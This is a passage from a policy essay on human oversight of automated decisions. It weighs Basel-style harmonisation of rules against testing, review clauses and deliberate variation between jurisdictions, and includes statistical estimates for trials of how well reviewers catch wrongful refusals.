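The Basel Accords, international banking standards that include rules on how much capital banks must hold, are a precedent. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, argues that these rules gave banks around the world an incentive to hold securitised assets, which are interests in bundles of loans. Many of the bundles contained risky American mortgages. In January 2007, institutions from outside the United States sponsored close to half of a $1.2 trillion market in short-term funding that typically paid for such assets. When mortgage defaults rose, panic spread worldwide.

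The capital rules were only one cause. Romano also gives a large role to a run on short-term lending that bank regulators hardly monitored. But the case shows how a regulatory error can spread when firms everywhere respond to the same rule. Romano adds that harmonised rules are slow to correct because many countries must agree on each revision.

A standard on human oversight could spread a mistake in a similar way. Suppose its drafters wrongly believed that a confidence score helps reviewers find errors. National bodies would republish the standard under their own labels, and suppliers would build the score into their products and sell the same interface in every market. If reviewers deferred to high scores, correcting the problem would require revising the standard, voting on it again and replacing the products.

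The comparison with bank capital rules is limited because one bank's collapse can bring down others, whereas a wrongful loan refusal in Denver doesn't cause one in Berlin. A faulty oversight standard would cause many separate harms at once, probably without a visible crisis, so it is less dangerous than a bad capital rule but may take longer to detect.

Uniformity also has advantages. The midpoint of the Commission's cost estimate for the AI Act is €6,500 per system, so a supplier that had to meet three different versions of the requirements would pay €19,500. A small company would gain legal certainty if one set of documents proved compliance in several countries. People affected by automated decisions would find a familiar right easier to use.

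*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* advocates harmonising AI rules on the Basel model, with international baseline standards and mutual recognition. It argues that a common baseline in the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do much to stop companies from moving to places with weak rules. This argument supports rules on developing dangerous models better than it supports human review. A lender generally has to follow the law where its customers live, so it can't escape a duty to Colorado applicants by moving its servers.

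Standardising definitions, records and measures of error saves money and makes results easier to compare. The case for standardising how people review decisions is weaker while nobody knows which arrangement works best.

### Testing, reviewing and varying the rule

Green's proposal goes furthest towards testing the assumption behind human oversight. It would first rule out some uses of algorithms, such as those that violate fundamental rights. For the rest, an agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the software is. Trustworthy software could largely handle decisions that follow fixed rules. If a decision requires judgement and the software is unreliable, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people would normally decide alone, and the agency could add the software only if experiments showed that it improved their decisions.

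The agency would also have to monitor the arrangement after adopting it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities, because people's use of software changes over time. Green's example of public approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

A duty like this would have exposed many of the gaps in the six cases, since no agency could have assumed that its reviewers were effective. It would also produce evidence that others could use. The main objection is still cost, but regulators could leave most of the testing to the supplier and require a small employer only to check a sample of its own decisions. Public approval addresses the separate question of whether people want the system, and a council can approve a system that works badly.

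Some trials comparing oversight arrangements could be small. Suppose reviewers now catch 20% of wrongful refusals, and a new procedure might raise that to 40%. If every file were independent, a trial with about 80 known wrongful refusals in each group would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. But files handled by the same reviewer are not independent, because careful reviewers catch more mistakes than careless ones. If each reviewer saw ten of the wrongful refusals and the results had a correlation of 0.2, the trial would need about 230 per group. The same correction applies to the six regulators, whose agreement counts as fewer than six independent judgements.

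Researchers could run such trials on old files without risk to applicants, but undisputed mistakes are hard to find. An agency can often establish that it misread someone's income, but a lender rarely learns whether a person it refused would have repaid. Planting errors in the files would solve this problem, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

Review clauses, which require lawmakers to reconsider a rule after a set time, require fewer resources, but the review date may arrive without any new evidence. The GDPR already requires the Commission to evaluate the regulation every four years, but it doesn't require organisations to record how many wrong decisions their reviewers correct. A more useful clause would name the outcome to measure and require organisations to start collecting the data early. Making the rule expire automatically would put more pressure on lawmakers,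 but people could then lose their protection by accident if the legislature were deadlocked.

Deliberately varying rules between countries would reduce the risk of failing everywhere at once and help to show which rules work. In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, Romano proposes letting countries depart from the Basel standards if other countries' regulators approve the departure first. Those regulators would then monitor its effects and disallow it if it increased the risk to the financial system. AI regulators could allow similar departures from the human oversight rule, as long as each kept a minimum level of protection.

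Rules already vary considerably, for example between California, Colorado and the EU. But these differences came from politics, and regulators will learn little from them without a common measure of wrongful decisions. Even with such a measure, a state that chose stronger review might also have richer agencies or better software, which could explain its results. A fairer comparison would randomly assign different procedures to offices of the same agency and count how many wrongful refusals each office corrected.
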